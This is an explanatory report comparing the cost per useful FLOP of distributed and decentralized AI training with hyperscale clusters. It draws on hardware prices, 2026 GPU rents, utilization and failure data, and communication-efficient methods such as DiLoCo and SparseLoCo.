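# What distributed AI training costs per useful FLOP compared with hyperscale clusters

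## What is compared and how a useful FLOP is priced

Distributed AI training means training one model on machines in several places instead of in a single datacenter. Large companies do it across their own sites because the biggest runs need more electricity than one location can easily supply. Smaller companies and groups of volunteers do it over the ordinary internet because they own no large site. When the machines have many owners, the training is also called "decentralized". Decentralized runs have grown quickly from a very low base. The largest had used roughly a thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

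Promoters of decentralized training often say it is cheaper because many computers do little for most of the day. The cost also matters to governments, because many proposals for monitoring AI rely on frontier training staying in a few large, visible places. It will probably stay there for as long as that is cheaper.

Rental prices alone don't show whether distributed or single-cluster training is cheaper, because an hour on one machine may advance a model much further than an hour on another. Computer scientists measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. A *useful* FLOP here is one that a well-run single cluster would also have needed to produce a model of the same quality. If a distributed run performs 10 units of computation to produce a model that a single cluster could have made with 7, its owners have paid for 10 units, of which 7 were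 useful.

### How a model learns on many chips

A language model consists of parameters, often billions of numbers that together determine how it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts these numbers in steps, each using a batch of text. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes the three operations in each step for a single GPU. In the forward pass, the model makes its predictions. The backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and the resulting list of numbers is the gradient. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that a model of only 2 billion parameters at Argonne National Laboratory was trained on 7.77 trillion tokens in 154,391 steps, or about 50 million tokens per step.

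The amount of arithmetic follows from these operations. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, because it has to compute gradients both for the parameters and for the intermediate results that connect the layers. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

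The rule leaves out some smaller items but is accurate enough for cost estimates. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

No single accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU or Google's TPU) has enough memory or speed to train a model as large as Llama 3 70B. Training with the common optimizer Adam takes about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, so a TPU v5p with 96 gigabytes has room for about 9 billion parameters at most. Even with enough memory, one such chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need more than a thousand years to train Llama 3 70B. With 8,960 of them, training takes about 44 days, according to *Training LLaMA 3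 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a replica (a full copy of the model) and processes its own slice of the batch. Different slices produce different gradients, so the replicas average their gradients before every update to keep their parameters identical. This averaging is called synchronization, and the amount of data each replica must send depends on the number of parameters, not on how many tokens it has processed.

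So whether chips wait for the network depends on how much text each one processes between exchanges. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from the same textbook, shows that the network keeps up as long as the number of tokens per chip exceeds the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its network speed. For a TPU v5p using one axis of its dedicated network, the threshold is about 2,550 tokens per chip per step. If the network were a thousand times slower, each chip would need a thousand times as many tokens. However, engineers cannot keep enlarging the batch, because beyond a certain size the gradient is already nearly free of noise, more text per step adds little, and training can become unstable.

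When a model is too large for one chip's memory, engineers also have to split the model itself. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers and has to combine partial results within each one, so Foreman advises keeping it within one machine. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different machines and passes intermediate results from one to the next, which puts less load on the network. Most decentralized training so far has relied on data parallelism, according to Epoch AI, though some developers, notably Pluralis Research, have also split models across machines.

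### The four arrangements

A **hyperscale cluster** has tens of thousands of accelerators or more on one campus, joined by a dedicated fast network. Epoch AI estimates that the largest at the end of 2025, Anthropic's New Carlisle site, had the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Fast synchronization at this size is expensive because, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a large cluster needs more layers of switches than a small one, and the cost of the optical parts climbs steeply. To limit this cost, builders make "islands" with very fast connections inside and slower ones between them. Communication therefore adds to the cost of a hyperscale cluster too, mostly through the purchase price of equipment and less through lost time.

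**Linked datacenters** are several large sites with one owner, joined by dedicated fiber and used for one training run. According to SemiAnalysis, Google could connect its sites in Ohio, or those in Iowa and Nebraska, and use several gigawatts of power to train a single model. The machines are the same as in a hyperscale cluster, but the distance between them, the cost of fiber and perhaps the price of electricity differ.

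**Pooled clusters** are small groups of datacenter accelerators that different parties own or rent and that train together over the internet. INTELLECT-1 and the more recent, much larger Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, were trained this way. INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved participants, whereas anyone could join the Covenant-72B run (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). Admission rules affect cost because someone has to check the work of strangers.

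A **volunteer network** consists of consumer machines that private owners lend to a shared training run. Pluralis Research has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way. Other projects are much smaller, such as CrowdGPT, whose starting weights take up about 1 gigabyte at two bytes per parameter, which implies roughly 500 million parameters.

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into "organizational" training by one owner and "community-driven" training by many. This division is too coarse for comparing costs, though sensible for questions of control, because it puts a rented server full of H100s in the same class as a gaming computer in someone's bedroom. According to the survey, links within a cluster can exceed 200 gigabits per second, while community-driven training has less than 10, and speeds between distant sites can drop to a few hundred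 megabits per second.

### Full cost, marginal cost and market price

An hour on an accelerator can be priced in three ways. The full cost includes electricity and wear, plus a share of the price of the machine, building, network and staff. The marginal cost is what one more hour costs somebody who already has the machine, mainly electricity and wear. The market price is what a renter pays, which can be above or below the owner's full cost depending on demand. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) used $2 an hour as the approximate market rate for an H100 in December 2025.

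The economic case for decentralized training rests largely on marginal cost. Nous Research, which runs a training network called Psyche, argues in *Democratizing AI* that underused hardware makes it possible to train models "without high investment costs". This is correct for a machine that would otherwise stand idle, because the owner has already paid for it and can't recover the money by leaving it switched off. But if the owner could rent the machine out, each hour of training costs the market rent they give up. If people buy machines in order to take part, the full cost counts, including the purchase price.

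INTELLECT-1 does not fit the idle-hardware story very well. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that, at the time of the run, supporters could contribute only by renting H100s through Prime Intellect's own platform. The project received this computation as a donation, but supporters paid the platform's ordinary rental price for it. A run can therefore look nearly free in its organizer's accounts while the participants together pay as much as any other customer would, or more. Networks that reward participants with newly issued cryptocurrency shift the cost toward the holders of that currency.

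Both sides of a comparison need the same cost basis. Comparing a volunteer's electricity bill with the full cost of a new datacenter can show whether the volunteer's idle machine is worth using, but not which of the two systems to build. Hyperscale clusters have idle hours too, when their marginal cost is also low.

Advertised discounts need similar care. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, quote figures from two networks that rent out other people's machines. Theta promised savings of 50 to 70 percent in late 2025, and Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85 percent relative to Amazon's cloud. Amazon's price includes a profit margin that a laboratory with its own cluster does not pay, so such a laboratory would save less by switching. All these figures are also prices per hour, and interruptions can increase the number of hours a run needs. Dong and colleagues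 note that machines a provider may take back at short notice are cheap, but their prices fluctuate, and the repeated work and waiting after an interruption lengthen the run and raise its total cost.

### The cost formula

A formula can separate these effects. If one accelerator costs *p* dollars for an hour and has a peak speed of *F* FLOP per second, it can perform at most 3600 × *F* operations in that hour.

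No chip reaches that. While it is computing, only a share *m* of its peak speed goes into the model's own arithmetic, and for part of the hour it is not computing at all, because it is waiting, synchronizing or out of service. If *a* is the share of paid time that it spends computing, the hour yields 3600 × *F* × *m* × *a* operations. Some of these never reach the finished model, because the run repeats them after a failure, uses them to check somebody else's work or throws them away. Dividing by the redundancy factor *r* removes them. Multiplying by the statistical efficiency *s* then converts what is left into the computation that a single cluster would have needed for the same quality. Price divided by yield gives:

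**cost per useful FLOP = (*p* × *r*) / (3600 × *F* × *m* × *a* × *s*)**

| Symbol | Meaning | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Dollars per accelerator-hour | Expensive hardware, power, network or staff |
| *F* | Peak FLOP per second | Older or weaker chips |
| *m* | Utilization while computing | Small slices of work, slow memory |
| *a* | Computing share of paid time | Slow links, waiting, outages |
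| *s* | Useful FLOP per FLOP of training | Replicas that synchronize rarely or imprecisely |
| *r* | Computation paid for per unit that enters the model | Repeated, checking or discarded work |

Llama 3 70B provides a check on the units. A TPU v5p peaks at 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With *m* at 0.4 and the other factors at 1, one chip-hour yields 6.6 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP, and the whole training run takes about 9.5 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 10¹⁸ useful FLOP would cost about $3 and the run about $19 million.

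Some losses could plausibly go under more than one symbol, so the formula needs a rule to avoid counting them twice. Time when a chip is idle lowers *a*, and arithmetic that doesn't benefit the finished model raises *r*. Even a single cluster has both kinds of loss. Foreman describes runs at Argonne that reserve 522 nodes (server machines) to train on 512, so that spares can replace nodes that fail. The idle spares alone lower *a* to about 0.98. Saving a copy of a 20-billion-parameter model also stopped training for 23.6 seconds each time, until the engineers moved most of that work into the background. After a crash, any training since the last saved copy has to be repeated, which raises *r*.

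Charges not included in the accelerator's price, such as fees for internet traffic, belong in *p*, spread over the hours of the run. Leaving them out would favor the arrangements that send the most data over public networks.

### When distributed training breaks even

Distributed training is cheaper when its cost per useful FLOP is lower than the cluster's. Writing the formula once for each side and moving the hardware terms to the left gives the break-even condition, with *d* for distributed and *c* for the cluster:

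(*p*/*F*)d / (*p*/*F*)c < (*m* × *a* × *s* / *r*)d / (*m* × *a* × *s* / *r*)c

The left side is the relative price of the hardware per unit of peak speed, and the right side is the relative yield. If a distributed run gets 80 percent of the cluster's yield from the same peak speed, its hardware must cost less than 80 percent as much.

In an example with invented round numbers, both sides have the same *m*. The distributed run computes for 80 percent of its paid time, gets 0.7 useful FLOP from each FLOP of training and pays for 10 percent more computation than enters the model. For the cluster, *a*, *s* and *r* are all 1. The relative yield is then 0.8 × 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.51, so the distributed hardware has to cost about half as much per peak FLOP to break even. Each of the three losses is modest, but they multiply, and together they roughly double the cost of the model if the hardware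 costs the same.

The numbers are invented, but two are close to figures from practice. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1 computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, which makes *a* about 0.84, not counting other interruptions. DiLoCo is a family of methods in which replicas train alone for many steps between synchronizations. Epoch AI reports that going from one replica to eight under DiLoCo had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, which makes *s* about 0.67.

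The result in this example also depends heavily on the choice of *p*. Suppose the cluster's full cost is $2 per accelerator-hour, also an invented figure, and the distributed run uses identical chips. If participants rent them for $2 an hour, each useful FLOP costs almost twice as much as in the cluster. If they own idle chips that cost 30 cents an hour to run, each useful FLOP costs about 30 percent of the cluster's price. But if those owners could have rented the chips out for $2 an hour, counting that lost income brings the cost back to almost double. An advertised discount of 50 percent would roughly cancel the technical losses in this example, and one of 85 percent would make the distributed run much cheaper, provided the discount is measured against what the cluster's owner pays.

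### The missing cost figures

The most direct comparison would be to train two equally good models, one on distributed hardware and one in a hyperscale cluster, and compare the bills. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a large model. Allen and colleagues, whose survey is dated August 2026, reviewed the main decentralized projects and found that they "do not typically report total cost metrics". The projects had set out to show that decentralized training was possible at all. Even for Covenant-72B, the largest they knew of, Allen and colleagues found no statement of how efficiently it used computation and communication compared with training in a single datacenter. The model's own report compares it with centrally trained models on benchmark accuracy, which measures quality rather than cost.

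The criticism carries some weight because several of the people who wrote the survey work at blockchain companies, and they write that a favorable result could be a major selling point for the industry. They call for standard cost models and end-to-end comparisons in dollars, and they expect the answer to vary with the size of the model, how it is split, and whether the machines are a few small clusters or many consumer devices.

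They also warn that dollars per GPU-hour can mislead, and for training they prefer training steps per dollar. This measure is clearly better because it accounts for waiting and slow hardware. It would still overstate the value of a distributed run in which the model learns less from each step, so the formula here has a separate term for statistical efficiency.

Without end-to-end bills, the comparison has to combine hardware prices from one source, waiting times from reports of actual runs, and statistical efficiency from controlled experiments that are usually much smaller. These terms depend on one another. Replicas that synchronize less often spend more of their time computing, which raises *a*, but they also drift further apart between exchanges, which tends to lower *s*. Multiplying the best *a* from one project by the best *s* from another would therefore describe a run that nobody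 has carried out and that may not be possible.

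## What training compute costs in a hyperscale cluster

The owner of a cluster has to calculate what an accelerator-hour costs, whereas a renter can look up the price. Most of the owner's spending is on hardware bought before training starts and still usable afterwards, so the cost of a run depends on how much of the purchase price is attributed to it.

### From purchase price to yearly cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a chip costs in a cluster by multiplying its price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, such as memory, ordinary processors and the links between chips. Multiplying again by 1.23 adds the network between servers. A $10,000 chip therefore costs about $20,000 once it is part of a cluster.

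The hardware then loses value as better chips come out. Cottier and colleagues use a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves 72 percent of the value after one year, and they charge each run for the value lost while it lasts:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the same rate of loss converted to a continuous rate (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). The machines behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the final training run used up about $40 million in hardware value and electricity.

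For frontier models released up to 2023, chips made up an average of 44 percent of this cost, the rest of the servers 29 percent, the cluster network 17 percent and electricity 9 percent. The method leaves out buildings and the people who run them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers made up between 29 and 49 percent of the total development cost for four models. That pay does not belong in *p*, since a distributed project needs researchers too.

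A more recent cost model from Epoch AI includes the building. It covers a typical American datacenter owned by a large cloud company, with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment in Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. In the model, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. An earlier version, for a smaller site with H100 servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt.

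Construction costs roughly show how the $8.5 billion divides up. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power requires $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of other spending, mainly on buildings and on power and cooling equipment. Switches and other shared equipment also need power, so the figures per gigawatt of all computing equipment are lower, at about $26 billion and $12 billion. The cost model's yearly charge, including a return for investors, is 24 percent of the hardware's price and 13 percent of the building's. That makes about $6.3 billion for hardware and $1.6 billion for the building, and electricity adds $0.6 billion.

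| Part of the cost | Frontier models up to 2023 | 1 GW site with GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 44% | about 36% |
| Rest of the servers | 29% | about 24% |
| Cluster network | 17% | about 14% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | not counted | about 19% |
| Electricity, including cooling | 9% | about 7% |

The right-hand column splits the hardware cost in the older proportions from Cottier and colleagues, so its first three rows are the least certain. The rows add up to the full $8.5 billion without site staff, maintenance and taxes, so the true shares must be a little lower. Site staff appear to be a minor expense.

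The largest uncertainty is how long the hardware stays useful. Epoch AI's site would cost about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. Evidence from 2026 favors a longer life. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, some for another four years. Months before, financial analysts had criticized companies for spreading the cost of GPUs over six years. However, the renewals happened during a shortage, and a surplus of newer chips could shorten the useful life again.

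### What a gigawatt and a GPU cost

Published prices for a gigawatt of data center capacity range from $35 billion to about $60 billion. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's analysis of company filings, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said $50 billion in October 2026. The same month, Bank of America estimated $49 billion per gigawatt, and $57 billion for sites built mainly for AI.

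Huang's gigawatt includes all the electricity that a facility can draw, while Epoch AI's includes only what the servers draw. IREN, a company that builds AI datacenters and rents them out, needs 1.6 megawatts of total capacity for each megawatt of computing equipment. Its site for Microsoft costs $43 to 45 million per megawatt of computing equipment, including $29 million for servers. The site therefore costs about $28 million per megawatt of total capacity, far below Huang's figure. Bernstein suggested that Nvidia's high numbers are based on future, more expensive GPUs, which would explain at least part of the gap.

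*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. For Blackwell, ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a hardware price of just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks, or about $2.6 million per rack. Bernstein's figure is $3.4 million per rack for the computing hardware, or about $47,000 per GPU, plus $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it.

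Converting the yearly cost per megawatt to an hourly cost per GPU requires knowing how many GPUs a megawatt supports. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300 GPUs, a slightly newer version of the GB200, so one megawatt supports about 480. Epoch AI's $8.5 million per megawatt then comes to about $17,700 per GPU per year, or **$2.02 per GPU-hour**. The hourly cost would be $3.09 with the three-year lifespan and $1.66 with the seven-year one.

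### Electricity and cooling

Epoch AI uses an industrial electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2024 average that gives more weight to states with many datacenter projects. The computing equipment draws 71 percent of its rated power on average, and cooling and electrical losses add 14 percent to that. The ratio of the site's total power to its computing equipment's power, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is therefore 1.14.

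For a gigawatt site, these inputs give an annual bill of about $590 million, or 14 cents per GPU-hour. Electricity is therefore about 7 percent of the full cost. If its price doubled, an hour of training would cost about 7 percent more, and a site with free electricity would save only the same small amount. Cheap power alone cannot make up for a substantial loss of efficiency elsewhere. (Whether one site can get enough power is a different problem.)

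A builder also has to plan for the hottest and busiest hours. Epoch AI estimates a PUE of 1.4 at peak load. For every watt the GPUs use, the other parts of the servers use about 0.53 watts, switches and other shared equipment 0.21, and cooling and losses 0.70, so the facility needs 2.44 times the power of its GPUs. Peak demand affects the cost of the building more than the electricity bill, because the owner must install transformers and cooling for a peak that the site seldom reaches.

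### Rents in 2026

GPU rental prices rose sharply during 2026 after mostly falling for more than two years. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average H100 rent dropping from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025. Then demand for AI agents, images and video outgrew supply. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand H100s, which are rented by the hour without a commitment, had sold out by February. Even Amazon's interruptible B200 machines, which are normally discounted, cost $14 per GPU-hour.

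Prices kept rising in the second half of the year. CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI datacenters, told investors that it had raised prices by about 25 percent across its GPU types in July. By mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, so using advertised prices would overstate what renters pay by more than a quarter. For newer chips, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 in late November.

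By then there were signs that rents were starting to fall. The B300 price had dropped 5.7 percent in a week, although H100s, H200s and B200s were still getting more expensive. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11 an hour (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Over the whole year, though, rents rose while the prices AI companies charge their customers fell (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

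The length of the commitment makes a bigger difference than any of these monthly movements. Cape Fear Advisors collected contract prices from company filings and presentations:

- CoreWeave charged about $40 million per megawatt per year for contracts of three to six months signed in the third quarter of 2026. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, this is about $9.50 per GPU-hour, very close to the late-November price of a B200.
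- IREN's recent three-year contracts bring in more than $20 million, or at least $4.80 per GPU-hour.
- For five years, Nvidia pays IREN about $18.2 to 18.7 million, and Microsoft pays it $9.7 million, or roughly $4.40 and $2.30 per GPU-hour.

The contracts also differ in their dates, chips and customers, so the length of the commitment does not explain all of the fourfold gap between CoreWeave's price and Microsoft's. CoreWeave does not disclose which megawatts it counts. If it counts all the power its sites draw, each megawatt supports fewer GPUs than assumed here, and using IREN's ratio of 1.6, the price would be about $15 per GPU-hour.

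### Why owners pay less than renters

Cottier and colleagues found that the same training runs cost about twice as much on average at public cloud rates as under their ownership method. In late 2026 the gap is larger for short rentals and has almost disappeared for the best long contracts. For example, Microsoft's $9.7 million per megawatt is 14 percent above the $8.5 million that Epoch AI estimates for an owner.

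A provider that rents out machines for a few months risks having to rent them for less afterwards, or not at all, and it charges the customer for that risk. An owner, or a customer with a five-year contract, bears the risk instead. Anyone who bought GPUs in 2026 to avoid high rents will have saved money only if there is still enough work for the machines in 2029.

Large companies also borrow more cheaply. IREN paid about 7.1 percent on loans for the Microsoft site, because Microsoft is a very reliable payer, but 9 percent on loans for its less creditworthy customers. Since hardware makes up most of the cost and the owner pays for it in advance, a difference of about two percentage points adds noticeably to the cost of each hour of compute.

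Google can save on chips because it designs its own TPUs and does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 cluster cost $8,665 per GPU to manufacture, including servers and network, which is a small part of what customers pay. They treat this as a lower limit for Google's costs because it excludes chip design. Still, the cheapest hyperscale training probably runs on chips that nobody outside the company can buy.

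Cloud companies that train their own models also give up the rent customers would have paid for the machines. The bank HSBC estimates that the large ones earn $17 to 18 million per megawatt per year from their customers, or about $4.20 per GPU-hour. The $2.02 is the right figure for deciding whether to build a cluster, but $4.20 is a better estimate for deciding how to use one during a shortage, at least when the number of machines is too small for renting them out to lower the market price.

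### Utilization

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training its 405-billion-parameter model used 43 percent of the GPUs' peak speed on 8,192 H100s and 41 percent on 16,384, the most it used. Utilization fell to 38 percent when the model trained on very long texts. Memory transfers, communication between GPUs and idle time in the pipeline accounted for the rest.

A year later, Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained on 32,000 GPUs. Llama 3 had reached nearly the same speed, 400 trillion, on its full cluster, even though Behemoth used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. If Behemoth's GPUs were H100s, they ran at about 39 percent of their 16-bit peak but only 20 percent of their 8-bit peak. In the cost formula, *F* and *m* therefore have to refer to the same number format.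 For a large, well-run cluster, 40 percent of the 16-bit peak is a reasonable value.

### Hardware failures

During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them caused by faulty hardware. That is about one every three hours, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At this rate, a single H100 would run for almost six years between interruptions, but the GPUs in such a run depend on one another at every step, so one fault can stop them all.

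Meta nevertheless spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. If interruptions caused all of the lost time, each one took at most about 19 minutes, including repeated work. In the formula, the 90 percent covers both the computing share *a* and the repeated work in *r*.

Larger clusters lose more time to failures. At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, and 19-minute stops would take up more than half of the time. A cluster of that size needs more reliable hardware, much faster recovery, or software that lets the remaining GPUs continue while engineers replace the broken ones. Companies do train at this scale, so they must have made progress on some of these. But no failure count as detailed as Meta's is available for the largest clusters of 2026, so the 90 percent figure is an assumption for them.

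### The baseline cost per useful FLOP

Nvidia's specifications give peak 16-bit speeds of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each GPU in a GB200 rack and 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H100. With Meta's figures of 40 percent utilization and 90 percent useful time, and a statistical efficiency of 1 by definition, a GB200 yields

3600 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per hour.

An H100 yields 1.3 × 10¹⁸. Dividing the hourly prices by these yields gives the cost of 10¹⁸ useful FLOP:

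| Hardware and terms | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10¹⁸ useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, owned (Epoch AI) | $2.02 | $0.62 |
| Blackwell, five years (Microsoft and IREN) | $2.31 | $0.71 |
| Blackwell, three years (IREN) | $4.76 or more | $1.47 or more |
| Blackwell, three to six months (CoreWeave) | $9.51 | $2.94 |
| H100, market transactions (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $2.14 |

The Blackwell rows assume the GB200's speed and 480 GPUs per megawatt for every contract, although some contracts may include other chips. They also assume that engineers achieve the same utilization on Blackwell GPUs as Meta did on H100s. Either assumption could be off by 10 or 20 percent. An error of that size could erase the gap between the first two rows, but not the doubling of the cost from the five-year contract to the three-year ones, or from three years to a few months. The owner's cost could be anywhere from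 about $0.51 to $0.95, depending on how long the hardware lasts.

For short rentals, the H100 is a better buy than the newer B200. A B200 has a little more than twice the peak speed of an H100, but in late 2026 it cost about three and a half times as much to rent. According to SemiAnalysis, the newest systems are priced by demand for running very large models for customers, which they do best, while H100s can still offer the best value for training. Pooled clusters may benefit because they consist largely of datacenter GPUs like the H100.

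At these rates, the computation for Llama 3 70B would cost about $4 million on an owned GB200 cluster and $13 million on rented H100s. Before counting any time lost to slow connections, a group that rents H100s at the market rate and trains over the internet therefore pays more than three times as much as a hyperscale owner, and the same as a group renting H100s in a single datacenter.

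## Time lost to communication over slow links

When two groups rent the same chips at the same price, any difference in their cost per useful FLOP comes from how the machines use the paid hours. The most obvious loss is time spent waiting for the network, which lowers the computing share *a*.

Without special methods, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take roughly 5,000 years. Epoch AI considers such a model, with 671 billion parameters, trained on machines that upload at 60 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home connection. If the machines synchronize after every step, each has to send and receive 671 billion 32-bit numbers, which takes about eight days, and training takes about 235,000 steps. A model that synchronizes within ten minutes on the same connection could have only about 600 million parameters.

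### Fewer and smaller messages

DiLoCo reduces the number of synchronizations. All replicas start from the same parameters, and each takes hundreds of ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the data. Each replica then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with to get a pseudo-gradient. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients, and in the outer step a second optimizer uses the average in place of a gradient to update the shared parameters. Every replica then copies the new parameters and starts again.

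*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the inner steps. For the outer step it used Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. In the main experiment, eight replicas communicated once every 500 inner steps instead of after every step. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters. Each message was still as large as before, but communicating 500 times less often would cut Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to about ten.

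Using fewer bits per number reduces communication time further. The software for INTELLECT-1 sorted the values of the pseudo-gradient into 256 buckets and sent only the bucket numbers, which take 8 bits each instead of 32. The receiving machine replaced each bucket number with the bucket's average value and added the results at full precision. Later methods use 4 bits or even 2. Using 4 bits cuts the ten years to a little over one.

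Rounding cannot go below one bit per number, so any further reduction means leaving numbers out. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, sends only the largest changes. It divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the largest in each (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*). For Covenant-72B, it picked 64 per block. Each needs 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072. This is the 146-fold compression that *Covenant-72B* reports.

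Each replica keeps the part it did not send, shrinks it by 5 percent and adds it to its next pseudo-gradient. This error feedback lets small, recurring changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. The extra arithmetic is negligible, at 0.03 percent per outer step.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a model with 512 million parameters. Multiplying their message sizes by the number of synchronizations gives about 2,500 gigabytes per replica for ordinary data parallelism, 84 for DiLoCo with 15 inner steps and 2.8 for SparseLoCo. (All of these methods can also reduce what the model learns from each FLOP, which counts under *s*.)

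With SparseLoCo, the amount each participant downloads can grow with the number of replicas. Each replica picks different positions, so the messages cannot be summed in transit without growing, and in Covenant-72B every participant downloaded every other participant's message. With 20 participants, each one uploads a message 146 times smaller than an uncompressed pseudo-gradient but downloads 19 such messages, which is only about 15 times less data than it would receive in an ordinary uncompressed synchronization. At around 75 participants, the download per parameter would be as large as with INTELLECT-1's 8-bit method.

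### Training during the transfer

In ordinary DiLoCo, replicas stop training while they exchange data. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this pause by dividing the model into fragments of three layers and synchronizing the fragments at different times. A model with 100 billion parameters and 108 layers has 36 fragments. One fragment synchronizes every few steps, but each trains for about 100 steps between synchronizations. The total data exchanged stays the same, but the network carries it as a steady stream instead of in bursts.

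The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the shared version arrives, each replica's copy has changed, so the software blends the two, for example by averaging them. This works well only if the delay is short, and Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five steps. Finally, the replicas send 4-bit numbers.

They simulated how fast the link between sites would have to be for a computing share of 95 percent, with 100 inner steps for the DiLoCo methods:

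| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronizing at every step | 222 Gbit/s | 268 Gbit/s | 391 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With all the improvements, the largest model can use the slowest link, because the simulation assumes that one step takes 4.9 seconds for the largest model and only 0.1 seconds for the smallest. The longer step leaves more time for the transfer. A developer who added chips to shorten the step would need a faster link.

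The simulation considers only the bandwidth between sites, so evidence from real hardware matters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) includes a recording of the operations in a real run. Synchronization took longer between distant sites than within one site, but it fit within a single training step, so the chips did not have to wait.

### The formula for the computing share

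Suppose each replica takes *H* inner steps of *t* seconds between synchronizations. If *V* is the amount of data it has to transfer each time and *B* is the speed of its link, then without overlap

***a* = *H* × *t* / (*H* × *t* + *V* / *B*)**

If the transfer happens entirely during training, the replica waits only when the transfer takes longer than the inner steps, so the denominator becomes the larger of *H* × *t* and *V* / *B*.

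*V* depends on how the replicas exchange data. A common method is to pass pieces of the pseudo-gradient around a ring, once to add them up and once to distribute the result. For *n* replicas of a model with *N* parameters, each replica sends

*V* = 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *N* × 32 / *k* bits,

where *k* is the compression relative to 32-bit numbers. *V* hardly grows with the number of replicas, because the fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* only rises from one half toward 1.

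With the same chips and the same amount of text, *V* and *t* both grow in proportion to *N*, so the two effects cancel and training a larger model does not necessarily lose a larger share of time to communication. Faster chips lose a larger share of their time because they finish their inner steps sooner but wait just as long for the data.

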